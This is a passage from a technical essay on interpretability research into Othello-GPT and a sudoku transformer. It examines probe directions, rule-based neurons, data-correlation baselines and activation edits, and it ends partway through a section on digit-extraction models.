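### What happens when the rule-based neurons are removed

The researchers first replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with their trees' predictions, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average activations, sharply reduced performance, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute, but the researchers had selected only neurons that the trees fit well.

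In a second, more specific test, the researchers took each of the 60 playable squares and chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero, then compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other, which served as the control. The table gives the averages for all 60 squares and for the 48 outside the central four-by-four area.

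| Effect on the legal move | All squares, target pattern | All squares, control | Outer squares, target pattern | Outer squares, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

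The neurons clearly matter more for the patterns that the trees assign to them, but how much more depends on the measure. The paper's abstract describes the effect as about 5 to 10 times stronger than in the controls, but this holds only for the strictest thresholds on the outer squares. On those squares, the logit drops 2.7 times as much as in the controls, and the probability drops twice as much. Part of the control effect may come from neurons that detect several patterns for the same move.

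Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than 10% of its original probability about two thirds of the time. Other components must therefore also promote it, and the researchers acknowledge that their method misses some of the mechanism. These components probably still rely on the same board representation, because when the researchers removed the probe directions after layer 5, a newly trained linear probe did no better than chance.

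### The naked-single circuit

The sudoku model has a more complete set of detectors for naked singles (cells where only one digit is possible). Kniazev and Fijalkow looked for neurons in the final MLP that respond to the number of possible digits in a particular cell. For each neuron and cell, they took the average activation when the cell was a naked single and subtracted the highest average for any other number of possible digits. Most differences were close to zero, but 91 were above 3. The corresponding neurons cover all 81 cells, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other 10.

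These neurons raise the logits of all nine digits in a cell together. They have almost no effect on other cells, so their role is to make the model choose that cell, not a particular digit.

To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 positions with two naked singles and replaced the activations of the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill with their averages. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other naked single rose by 0.66. This is much stronger evidence than the Othello ablations, because ablating one or two neurons was usually enough to change the model's choice, and the effect was specific to one cell.

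The experiment also shows why weights alone are a poor measure of how strongly a neuron affects a logit. Kniazev and Fijalkow calculated a boost of 3.00 from the outgoing weights, but removing the neurons lowered the logit by 11.4. Later layers could not have added to the effect because these neurons are in the final MLP. The calculation probably gives the boost per unit of activation, in which case an activation of about 4 would explain most of the difference. This is plausible because the researchers selected neurons whose average activation rose by more than 3.

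The link between the probes and these neurons is less clear, because Kniazev and Fijalkow identified the neurons by their activations and did not compare their incoming weights with the probe directions. In principle, one neuron could detect a naked single by counting possible digits. Suppose the residual stream has nine values for an empty cell, one per digit, equal to 1 if that digit is possible and 0 if not. A neuron with a weight of −4 on each value and a bias of 6 would then have an input of 2 when only one digit is possible and −2 or less when more are possible.

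Probes for possible digits are perfect in the middle layers, but this doesn't prove that the stream contains one fixed value for possible digits and another for impossible ones. A probe only needs a score that falls on the correct side of a threshold. Subtracting one point for each of the row, column and box that already contains the digit would be enough. Impossible digits would then score −1, −2 or −3, and the sum of nine such scores would not reliably identify a naked single. Comparing the neurons' incoming weights with the probe directions, and measuring the values along those directions, would help to show how the neurons identify naked singles.

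### Neurons that fit no simple rule

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 of Othello-GPT fall below the cutoff for a good tree. Some of them may follow rules with too many conditions for a tree to capture. A line with three enclosed discs has five conditions, including the empty square and the player's own disc at the far end, but a tree could test only four in a row. The 2024 investigation found that others fire at certain stages of the game regardless of the moves played, perhaps because corners and edges are more likely to be legal late in the game.

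Zhang blames superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so one neuron takes part in several unrelated features. To separate these features, Zhang replaced each MLP of the six-layer Othello model with a transcoder, a much wider layer trained to reproduce the MLP's output with few active units. In the first layer, 58.1% of the units analysed matched a rule with an F1 score above 0.99. The share fell to 1.8% in the last layer, so separating the features did not make the final step towards the predictions simple.

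The model uses some of the units that fit no simple rule. Zhang removed the least active units from the last layer until accuracy was about to fall below 99.5%, which left 800. Only two of these matched a rule with an F1 score above 0.99, although 494 scored above 0.90. Many of the better matches needed long trees that are hard to understand.

A neuron can also follow a clear rule but have little effect on the model's behaviour. For example, a neuron that detects six enclosed discs between two corners could match the probe directions and the unembedding perfectly but almost never fire. To measure how much of the behaviour the readable neurons explain, researchers have to count how often each one fires and measure what it adds to the logits when it does.

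## How much alignment comes from the data or the probe

A board-shaped pattern of cosines suggests a mechanism in the model, but correlations in the data can also produce this pattern. Neighbouring squares in Othello tend to have similar states, because players place discs next to other discs and every capture leaves a line of one colour. A probe trained on such boards can learn a direction for one square that partly reflects the squares around it, even if the model represents the squares separately.

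### How a probe picks up neighbouring squares

Suppose the model writes the states of two neighbouring squares, a and b, along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both states have variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The stream also contains unrelated signals, which act as noise with variance σ² in each direction. The linear probe that predicts a with the smallest average squared error is then proportional to

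(1 + σ² − ρ², ρσ²)

Without noise, the second entry is zero and the probe measures only a. Noise makes the reading of a uncertain, and b provides extra evidence about a, so the best probe also gives some weight to b's direction. For ρ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the probes for a and b are proportional to (1.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.75). Their cosine is 0.53, although the model's directions for a and b are perpendicular.

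Regularisation has the same effect. If there is no noise but training penalises long weight vectors with strength λ, the formula is the same with λ in place of σ². On a full board, squares that are further apart are usually less correlated, so their probe directions are less similar. A plot of the directions can therefore look like the board.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a plot, which projects Nanda and colleagues' probe directions onto the two dimensions in which they vary most. Neighbouring squares end up next to each other, and rows and columns form rough lines. The paper presents this as significant because the directions in Othello-GPT could have been arranged at random. But the probes might have shown some of this layout even if the arrangement were random. Li and colleagues found a similar layout with their own probes, and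 a jumbled version of the grid with probes on an untrained network. The untrained network had learned nothing about the board, so correlations between neighbouring squares are the likely cause.

Similar probe directions are therefore weak evidence about how the model stores the facts. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) makes this point about a family of probes that read a numerical value from a language model. Two values with similar probes can be read along similar directions, but their activations need not lie close together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that different features can have almost the same probe direction, and that a feature's probe direction can be almost perpendicular to its write direction. Neither can happen if all the vectors have lengths close to 1, so a probe's length is informative. If the write direction has length 1 and the probe reads exactly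 1 from it, the cosine between them is 1 divided by the probe's length.

### Correlations can shape the model too

The model's own directions may also follow correlations in the data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this without probes in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They listed which of 10,000 common words occur in each of 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, and trained autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it) on these lists. Each word has its own known direction in the compressed space.

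With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, as researchers had already seen in language models. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle when they analysed the correlations between the months directly, without the network. Words with related meanings also formed clusters, because a network with limited dimensions can use correlated words to help reconstruct one another, as when "December" is evidence for "Christmas". The clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but returned when the training penalised large weights.

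The number of available dimensions affects how features are arranged. In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations form a circle, the autoencoder reproduced the circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions it placed the features in opposite pairs, and with 12 it made them all perpendicular. Othello-GPT has 512 dimensions for 192 probe directions, so it may have little need to place the directions for correlated squares close together. But it also stores an unknown number of other features.

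Unlike patterns a probe creates, these patterns are part of the network, and an intervention might even show that the network uses them. But they are evidence only that the network has learned which things occur together. A network can represent the months in a circle without doing any calculation with dates.

### Tensor product probes and their baselines

Lee and colleagues tried to measure how much of Othello-GPT's board-shaped geometry comes from the data and the probe. An ordinary set of probes treats its 192 directions as unrelated, although "A4 is mine" and "A4 is empty" concern the same square, and "A4 is mine" and "B7 is mine" the same owner. Lee and colleagues' tensor product probe builds all 192 from shared parts. It has a vector r_s for each square s, a vector f_c for each answer c ("empty", "mine" or "yours") and a linear map M that turns an activation h into a matrix. The score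 for answer c on square s is

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ M(h) f_c

This score is still a weighted sum of the entries of h, so every combination of square and answer has an effective probe direction. Lee and colleagues calculated these directions from the three parts. They mean-centred these directions and the ordinary probes, then compared the two sets.

When the square vectors had 64 dimensions, the match was nearly perfect. Lee and colleagues explain that this was bound to happen, since 64 dimensions are enough to give every square its own dimension. Two dimensions are enough for the three answers, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. So a probe of this size is the ordinary set of probes written in another form. The cosines were still high when the square vectors had 56 dimensions, which forces the squares to share dimensions.

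A tensor product probe with 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for answers was 99% accurate with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probes. Lee and colleagues also compressed the ordinary probes by a standard method that keeps only their k main dimensions. At k = 80, which has about as many parameters as the tensor product probe, accuracy was 85%, and it reached 99% at k = 120. They conclude that the factorisation captures more than a general lack of variety among the directions.

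That comparison probably favors the tensor product probe. Its directions can span up to 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions, so k = 104 would be a fairer match than k = 80. Lee and colleagues also trained the tensor product probe in its compressed form but compressed the ordinary probes only after training.

The baselines are more informative. To test the geometry of the square vectors, Lee and colleagues took all 2,016 pairs of squares and calculated the cosine between their vectors. They then predicted each cosine from the average for all pairs the same number of rows and columns apart. The better this prediction, the more closely the vectors follow the board. They repeated the test for two other probes, both 99% accurate on their own data:

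| What the probe learned from | Variance explained by distance on the board |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Random codes for boards from real games | 0.24 |
| Boards with independently random squares | 0.03 |

Lee and colleagues made the random codes by drawing a random vector for each combination of square and answer, then adding up the 64 vectors that described each board. These codes have the same board statistics as the games but don't come from a trained network. They still give 0.24, so the data and the probe alone can produce a substantial part of the pattern. The bottleneck probably contributes, because a probe with 52 dimensions for 64 squares can save dimensions by giving correlated squares similar vectors.

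The result for random boards shows no board structure. The prediction uses 63 averages, one for each combination of row and column distance. By chance, 63 averages would explain about 3% of the variance in 2,016 unrelated numbers. The form of the probe therefore doesn't produce the geometry without correlations in the data.

The nearest neighbours of each square's vector show the same ranking. In Othello-GPT, about 60% of these neighbours belong to squares that touch that square on the board, and most of the others belong to squares on the same row, column or diagonal. Both baselines have many more neighbours with no such relation.

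The gap between 0.54 and 0.24 is good evidence that Othello-GPT's activations contain some board geometry of their own, but how much is less certain. The random codes contain only the board, while real activations also contain moves and predictions, which can act as noise and make a probe rely more on neighbouring squares. A stricter baseline would add a similar amount of unrelated signal to the random codes. The factorisation is also not unique, as Lee and colleagues note. An invertible change to the square vectors can alter their cosines without changing any score, if M is changed to match. The 0.54 therefore describes the factors that this training procedure finds, not the raw probe directions.

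Lee and colleagues say they do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or uses separate representations of squares and owners, and they leave the connection with the model's mechanisms for future work. Editing activations with the factors changed the predicted moves as intended, but ordinary probe directions worked about as well, so the result doesn't favour the factorised form.

Zhang and McCoy came closer to testing whether a network can use such a structure. They fitted tensor products to the hidden states of small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences, then gave the fitted states to the networks' decoders. The decoders produced the correct output 99.97% of the time on average. Because the decoder is part of the network, the fitted states must contain what the network needs to produce its output. For the language models, the fit explained more than 60% of the variation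 in the activations. Zhang and McCoy also used the fit to construct probes and analogies between sentences. These worked about as well as the usual versions, but neither involves the model's later layers.

### Rows, columns and boxes in sudoku

The sudoku model's probes show an even more regular pattern. For each digit, Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the probe directions for whether that digit is still possible in each of the 81 cells. After layer 6, the probes for two cells that share a row, a column or a box have an average cosine of about 0.33. The average is about 0.65 for cells that share two of these, such as a row and a box, and close to zero for cells that share none.

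The similarities seem to be additive. For "2 is possible in row 7, column 4", the cosine was 0.36 with a cell that shares only the box and 0.29 with one that shares only the row. It was 0.68 with a cell that shares the box and a row or column, which is close to the sum of the other two. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the model stores facts about whole rows, columns and boxes, and that the probe for a cell combines three of them.

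A short calculation supports this. Suppose facts such as "there is a 2 in row 7" have perpendicular directions of equal length. The probe for a cell is then minus the sum of its row, column and box directions. Two such probes have a cosine of 1/3 if they share one of the three directions and 2/3 if they share two. These values almost exactly match the observed cosines.

But a model that stores every cell separately could produce nearly the same numbers. A 2 is possible in an empty cell if none of the 20 other cells in its row, column and box contains a 2. If the model had a separate direction for "there is a 2" in each cell, the probe could subtract the directions for those 20 cells. Two cells in the same row but different boxes have 7 of these 20 cells in common, and two cells in the same row and box have 13. The table compares the two possibilities.

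| What the two cells share | Measured cosine | Row, column and box directions | Separate cell directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row, column or box | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Two of these | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| None, but their boxes are in line | near 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| None, and their boxes are not in line | near 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The regular sums in the first two rows of the table therefore don't distinguish between the explanations, but the near-zero cosines favour row, column and box directions. The map for the digit 2 did show a slight similarity between cells whose boxes are in line.

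Some of the alignment may also come from correlations in the puzzles. A 2 in row 7 rules out a 2 in every other cell of that row, so the labels for these cells are correlated regardless of the model. At the start of a puzzle, a digit is possible in about 40% of cases. If rows, columns and boxes excluded digits independently, this would imply a correlation of about 0.24 between cells that share one of them and 0.56 between cells that share two. The assumption is crude, but these correlations rise in the same order as the cosines.

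The study lacks the control that Lee and colleagues used. Training the same probes on random codes for real sudoku grids would show how much of the pattern comes from the puzzles. The codes should represent the contents of individual cells, so that any preference for rows, columns and boxes could come only from the data or the probe.

Probe accuracy is stronger evidence for the row, column and box account. In the middle layers, probes for the digits in a row, column or box are perfectly accurate, but probes for the digit in a cell are not, even though the input tokens name individual cells. If the model only stored its input, a cell's contents would probably be at least as easy to read as a row's, so the model seems to have reorganised the information.

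A weighted sum of three such readings is therefore enough for a perfect probe of whether a digit is possible in a cell. The same facts do not determine which digit a filled cell contains, because even if its row, column and box each contain a 2, those 2s could be in three other cells.

The directions are also stable. Row, column and box probes trained on any layer from 4 to 7 work almost perfectly on the other layers in that range, but probes trained on layers 1 to 3 fail on later layers. Probes trained at the end of the clues become less accurate as the model fills the grid, because more digits are present and the probes' thresholds no longer fit, but their scores still perfectly rank present digits above absent ones. This stability makes it less likely that each probe has adapted to one layer or stage of the puzzle, though the same correlations exist at every layer and stage.

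### Floors and headroom

Correlations in the data can inflate a probe's accuracy as well as its cosines. To account for this, Garg compares each score with a floor, the score that simple information about the input allows, and a ceiling, the best score possible with the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the probe recovers this share of it:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

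In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg calculated three floors for the black/white/empty labels, each using more information than the one before. The move number and the square's position give 62% accuracy. Adding whether anyone played on the square in the last four moves, and how far it is from the latest move, gives 66%. Adding who placed each disc and how long ago gives 80%. None of the three accounts for flips, so only a probe that exceeds 80% shows that the activations contain information about flips.

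| Probe | Accuracy | Highest floor | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.5% | 80% | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 89.2% | 80% | 45% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 98.6% | 81% | 92% |

Disc placement alone can explain the accuracy of the linear black/white/empty probe. The floor came from nonlinear classifiers, which gave it an advantage, but a linear classifier with the same placement information still reaches 76%. The linear mine/yours/empty probe is far above its floor, so its accuracy must depend on the effects of flips. Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square. The 99.6% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues reported would cover about 98% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy.

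The share of headroom a probe recovers depends on the floor. With a floor based only on the move number and position, the linear black/white/empty probe would recover 33% of the headroom and seem to show some knowledge of the board. A floor that used a few simple rules to predict flips would be higher than 80%, which would lower every share in the table.

An untrained network provides another baseline. In Li and colleagues' results for the black/white/empty labels, linear probes on the untrained network improve on always guessing "empty" by about three quarters as much as linear probes on the trained network do.

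Similar problems affect probes on language models. Garg re-examined published probes that predict the location of a named place from Llama-2's activations. For places around the world, the spelling of the name alone explains 61% of the variation in location. The probe on the largest model explains 91%, a gain equal to 77% of the variation that spelling leaves unexplained. For places in New York City, the figures are 33% and 36%, so the probe adds almost nothing beyond spelling.

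Even a probe that recovered all the headroom would not show that the model uses the information.

### The same circle, possibly different algorithms

Even when the geometry is real and the model uses it, the geometry may not reveal the calculation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 59. After training, the embeddings usually placed the numbers on circles. For one circle, the embedding of a is

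E_a = (cos wa, sin wa)

where w is a multiple of 2π/59. A network can add numbers on a circle in at least two ways.

In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. It has to multiply entries of the two embeddings to do this, and the logit for an answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)). In the pizza algorithm, it averages the two embeddings, which gives a point inside the circle:

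(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The point's direction depends on the sum a + b, up to a reversal, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference a − b. The network can then find the answer with an operation like the absolute value instead of multiplication. The resulting logit is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)). This method is unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. Using several circles with different values of w can compensate for these errors.

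Zhong and colleagues could not use the circles to tell the two algorithms apart, so they looked at the outputs. The logit for the correct answer depended strongly on a − b in a network with uniform attention, as the pizza formula predicts, but hardly at all in a network with ordinary attention. When they restricted the embedding to one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the uniform-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

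This network's embedding also contained circles that the network barely used. The network was 99.7% accurate with only the three main circles, but 16.7% accurate with only three others that were also clearly visible. A probe for position on one of those minor circles could align perfectly with the embedding while measuring something that hardly affects the network's answer.

Later work disputes that the "clock" and "pizza" networks use different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both follow the same abstract algorithm despite low-level differences. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined 703 trained networks, along with Zhong and colleagues' original models. In both kinds of network, the inputs to neurons of the same frequency formed almost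 the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

Zhong and colleagues' tests are still used. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values on the clock side for all its networks. But it shows that a good fit can mislead, because each formula explains 81% of the variance in logits generated by the other. Tests on the logits also can't establish how the earlier layers work. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues gave a network the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them together, its internal representation was a torus (the surface of a ring) rather than a disc, and the output depended much less on a − b.

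Calling Zhong and colleagues' two networks "different algorithms" may therefore be too strong. The warning about embeddings still holds, because circular embeddings can lead to either a disc or a torus in the next layer.

### Controls for an alignment claim

No single control covers all these alternatives. A claim that probe directions align in a meaningful pattern needs at least five:

1. Shuffle the cells. Assign the probe directions to cells at random many times and measure the pattern each time. This shows whether the match with the board is better than chance for this particular set of vectors, which is a fairer test than the chance level for random directions. It can't exclude correlations between neighbours, because shuffling removes their effect too.
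2. Train the same probes on an untrained model. Nanda and colleagues did this for accuracy, and researchers can compare cosines between probes in the same way. Any pattern that remains comes from the data, the architecture or the probe.
3. Train them on random codes with the same board statistics. Unlike an untrained model, a random code lets the researcher decide exactly what the activations contain.
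4. Repeat the probe training with several seeds and samples of data. If a cosine varies between 0.2 and 0.5 from one probe to the next, a single value of 0.4 means little.
5. Mean-centre both sets of vectors, so that arbitrary shifts in the rows don't affect the cosines.

The random codes are too weak a control on their own when the claim concerns the unembedding. Random vectors have no relation to the unembedding rows, so probes trained on them would show no alignment, and the model would exceed that baseline too easily. A better code would also include the model's predicted moves, written along the real unembedding rows. If a probe trained on this code for "A1 is empty" aligned with the row for A1, the correlation between empty squares and legal moves would be enough to explain the alignment.

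Training several copies of the model is also useful, but agreement between them doesn't rule out the data as the cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the geometry of networks trained from different seeds. The arrangement of features varied widely between networks when the inputs were uncorrelated, but was nearly identical when all the inputs were strongly correlated.

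## Checking alignment by changing the representation

Baselines can show that probe directions reflect more than the data, but not that the model's predictions depend on those directions. To test this dependence, researchers change the board the model represents during a run and check whether its predicted moves fit the new board.

### Flipping and erasing discs

Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's board by simple addition. If x is the residual stream and w is the probe direction for the state that a square should have, the edited stream is

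x′ = x + αw

where α sets the strength of the edit. To turn an opponent's disc on D4 into one of the player's own, they added the direction for "D4 is mine". To erase the disc, they added the direction for "D4 is empty". They did this at every layer. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used the same technique on a transformer that plays chess, and notes that adding the vector to the bias of a layer's MLP has the same effect.

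Each of the 1,000 test cases combined an unfinished game with a target board. Nanda and colleagues took as many of the model's top-ranked moves as there were legal moves on the target board, then counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. The table gives the average number of these errors. It includes the method of Li and colleagues, which changes the activations in several small steps until a nonlinear probe produces the desired output.

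| Change to the board | No edit | Li and colleagues' method | Adding the probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Error counts are whole numbers, so an average of 0.10 means that at least about nine in ten edits produced no errors. A random disturbance could spoil the predictions, but would almost never produce exactly the legal moves for a particular different board. The results are therefore strong evidence that later layers read the represented board, and that the probe directions overlap with the directions those layers read.

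If a component reads the stream along r, the edit changes its reading by α(r · w), so a large α can make up for a small cosine between r and w.

The edits also worked late in the game, when the model often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board. They left an average of 0.112 errors per position across 1,000 such positions. Othello-GPT also represents which discs the latest move flipped, but editing this feature worked less well. Nanda and colleagues picked one flipped disc and subtracted its "flipped" direction, which reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486. This is a fall of 71%, compared with 96% for the colour edits. The model seems to use this feature, but the edit does not fully undo the flip.

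Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, mapped the effects of such edits across the board. They chose one move, edited the model's representation of each square in turn at layer 6, and recorded how much the move's logit changed. In their example, the logit rose when an edit would make an illegal move legal and fell when it would make a legal move illegal.

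This is the causal counterpart of the cell-by-cell similarity map. It includes the effects of the remaining layers and, unlike the fixed cosines, can change with the board position. For example, flipping B2 should affect A1 when C3 holds one of the player's own discs, but not when the diagonal cannot be completed.

### An edit to A1 that also flipped B2

Nanda's first edits left newly legal moves with much lower probabilities than moves that were already legal, a gap that a count of top-ranked moves can hide. For *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a University of Chicago project, Baldwin (2024) trained a new copy of Othello-GPT on 5 million games and found that editing a single layer could be enough to close this gap. Flipping two discs at layer 4 removed the illegal moves from the predictions and gave the new legal moves about the same probability as the others.

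One edit, meant to flip only A1 from white to black, also flipped B2 in the model's representation. Flipping A1 alone should have left the legal moves unchanged in the position Baldwin chose, but after the edit the model gave the legal move B4 a low probability. This prediction was wrong for the board Baldwin intended, but consistent with the board the probes found after the edit.

This happens because the probe directions overlap, which produces the same spillover as in the two-feature example. Baldwin leaves open whether the model's own directions for the two squares overlap, or whether the probe for A1 includes some of B2's direction because the squares often have the same colour. The changed prediction shows that later layers responded as if B2 had flipped, but they would do so in either case, so the failed edit doesn't settle the question.

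An edit can avoid this spillover, at least in the probe readouts. If the probe directions are the rows of a matrix W, we can look for a change δ such that Wδ has the desired value for A1 and is zero for every other square. The pseudo-inverse of W gives the shortest such change. If the probes are exact, W is the inverse of the matrix of write directions, so inverting the full set of probes can recover the write directions.

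### Whole-board edits and the choice of layer

To replace entire boards, Baldwin chose a target score for every state of every square, used the pseudo-inverse to convert these scores into a vector of 512 numbers, and overwrote the whole residual stream with it. This removes anything in the stream that the board probes do not capture. In one example, the new board came from a different game, yet the model clearly separated the legal moves on that board from the illegal ones.

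This is stronger evidence than flipping one disc. At the edited position, the later layers could use only the substituted board and information that attention brought in from earlier positions. Those positions still contained the original game, so information from them would have pushed the model's predictions toward the wrong moves.

Across about 28,000 such edits, the model gave illegal moves the least probability when Baldwin edited at layers 4 and 5. Probe accuracy peaked later, at layer 6. The later layers mostly restored the original board after very early edits, while very late edits left the model too few layers to work out the legal moves.

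The location of the neurons that detect legal moves supports this explanation. The 2024 "bag of heuristics" investigation found many of them in layers 4 to 6, counting from zero. Baldwin appears to count from one, which would make them layers 5 to 7. In that numbering, an edit after layer 4 would reach all of these neurons, while an edit after layer 6 would miss most of them. A researcher who compares weights with the most accurate probe may therefore choose a layer where the model has already used much of the information the probe detects.

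Chawla and colleagues found a similar gap in a model trained on both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, a variant in which only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line flip. Some move sequences are legal in both games. Probes estimated which game was being played with about 90% accuracy in layers 5 to 8, but adding the corresponding direction changed the predicted moves substantially only at layer 5.

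### What a low cosine does not rule out

Chawla and colleagues also tested whether probes from one game could edit the board in another. Besides NoMidFlip, they used DelFlank, in which enclosed discs are removed instead of flipped and a player may move next to any disc of their own. They trained one transformer on ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip and another on ordinary Othello and DelFlank, then trained separate probes for each game.

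The corresponding probe directions had a cosine of about 0.95 for NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, but only about 0.67 for DelFlank. Even so, editing one game's board with the other game's probes worked almost as well as using its own. A moderate cosine with a direction that works is therefore weak evidence that a direction will fail.

Two directions with a cosine of 0.67 are about 48 degrees apart. If the model reads along the direction halfway between them, each is only about 24 degrees from it, a cosine of 0.91, so adding either one changes the value the model reads by the same amount.

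The strength of the edits may also have hidden some differences between the two sets of probes. Chawla and colleagues added the directions at all eight layers with a fixed strength that they had not fully optimised, and they acknowledge that this may push the model further than necessary. Weaker edits would better test whether the two sets work equally well.

Their model trained on two assignments of tokens to squares is a more extreme case, with two sets of probe directions that were almost perpendicular. Chawla and colleagues gave this model games in one assignment and rotated the residual stream at a single layer, using one rotation fitted to paired activations from both assignments. They scored the model's predictions against the moves in the other assignment, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every token the same probability. The predictions scored −2.9 without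 the rotation and were nearly perfect after a rotation at any of the first seven layers. The model can therefore use the same board structure along almost perpendicular directions, depending on the token assignment.

A component can respond to a feature even when its read direction is perpendicular to the probe. In the two-feature example, suppose a component reads along (0.6, 0.8). Its reading is 0.6a + b, which depends on a, but its read direction has a dot product of zero with the exact probe for a, (1, −0.75). Adding the probe direction would not affect this component, although adding a's write direction would. A zero cosine or a failed edit is therefore not enough to show that the model doesn't use a feature.

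### Removing the directions and training a new probe

A model might store the same fact in several places, so an edit to one copy could fail because later layers use another. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looks for extra copies in Othello-GPT by removing the directions a probe has found and training a new probe on what remains.

The researchers trained a probe for each square at the end of layer 5, using 50,000 games. The probes were 99.4% accurate on another 10,000 games. Because only the differences between a probe's three directions matter, the researchers removed the two-dimensional space that these differences span from the activations, then trained new probes on the same games. The new probes were 33% accurate, which the researchers describe as no better than random. They concluded that the board representation is unique.

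The result is evidence against a second linear copy of the square's state at that layer. If there were one along other directions, the new probe should have found it. The test doesn't rule out a nonlinear copy or copies at other layers.

However, 33% is surprisingly low. It is the chance level for three equally common answers, but the states of a square are not equally common. Nanda and colleagues reached 61.8% without any activations by always choosing each square's most common state at that point in the game. The new probe could also have used neighbouring squares, whose states are correlated with the missing one. In the two-feature example, removing the exact probe's direction leaves 0.6a + b, from which a new probe could still make a reasonable guess at a. The researchers may have balanced the three answers, but that alone would not remove these clues. The exact size of the drop is therefore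 hard to interpret, though a full second copy would have kept the accuracy high.

The test also doesn't directly show whether the model uses these directions, because the researchers measured only the new probe's accuracy, not the model's moves. Running the remaining layers on the reduced activations and counting illegal moves would test this. If the predictions stayed correct, the model would not need the removed directions at that layer.

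### Changing a row in sudoku

In the sudoku model, the edits use probe directions for rows, columns and boxes. One test used a puzzle with only one naked single, an 8 in row 2, column 6, to which the model gave a probability close to 1. The investigator subtracted a multiple of the probe direction for an 8 in row 2 from the activations after layer 4, which should make the model treat the row as if it already contained an 8.

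The probability of the 8 fell almost to zero. The model gave more weight to other digits, mostly in the same cell. The corresponding edits for column 6 and the box had the same effect. This suggests that the model chooses the cell partly independently of the digit, which is consistent with there being neurons in the last MLP that raise all nine digits of a naked single together.

A second test used a position without naked singles. The model's top predictions included a 4 in row 5, column 9, the only cell in that row where a 4 could go. Suppressing the 4 in column 9 raised the probabilities of other correct moves, but the model also incorrectly predicted a 4 in row 5, column 8. This error is at least compatible with the edit, because if column 9 already had a 4, the 4 in row 5 would have to go somewhere else.

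These examples are good evidence that the model uses facts about rows, columns and boxes, but they are less conclusive than the Othello results. They don't include an average error rate over many puzzles, and the edited grids don't always have a clear correct answer. For example, if an edit rules out 8 in a cell where every other digit is already impossible, no digit is correct for that cell.

### Decodable quantities that the output does not read

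Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a decodable representation of the world may lie in a part of the activation that later computation never uses.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, report a related case in transformers trained to extract digits. Each prompt contains a number N, a base B and a digit position D, where position 0 is the ones digit. The model has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

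⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, 255/16¹ is about 15.94, which rounds down to 15. The remainder after dividing 15 by 16 is 15, so the answer is 15. Three trained networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of numbers and bases.

Linear probes seemed to show that the model followed this formula. At the token for D, they explained all of the variance in B^D and 96% of the variance in both N/B^D and its rounded value. A linear regression on N, B and D alone explained only 25% of the variance in B^D and 50% in the other two.

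Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the D token. For each prompt, they chose donor prompts that differed in only one of the three inputs and had a different answer. At every layer, they replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the D token with the donor's, and left the rest of the model unchanged. If the output used N/B^D from this token, a donor with a different N should change the answer.

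| Input that differs in the donor | Model gives the original answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
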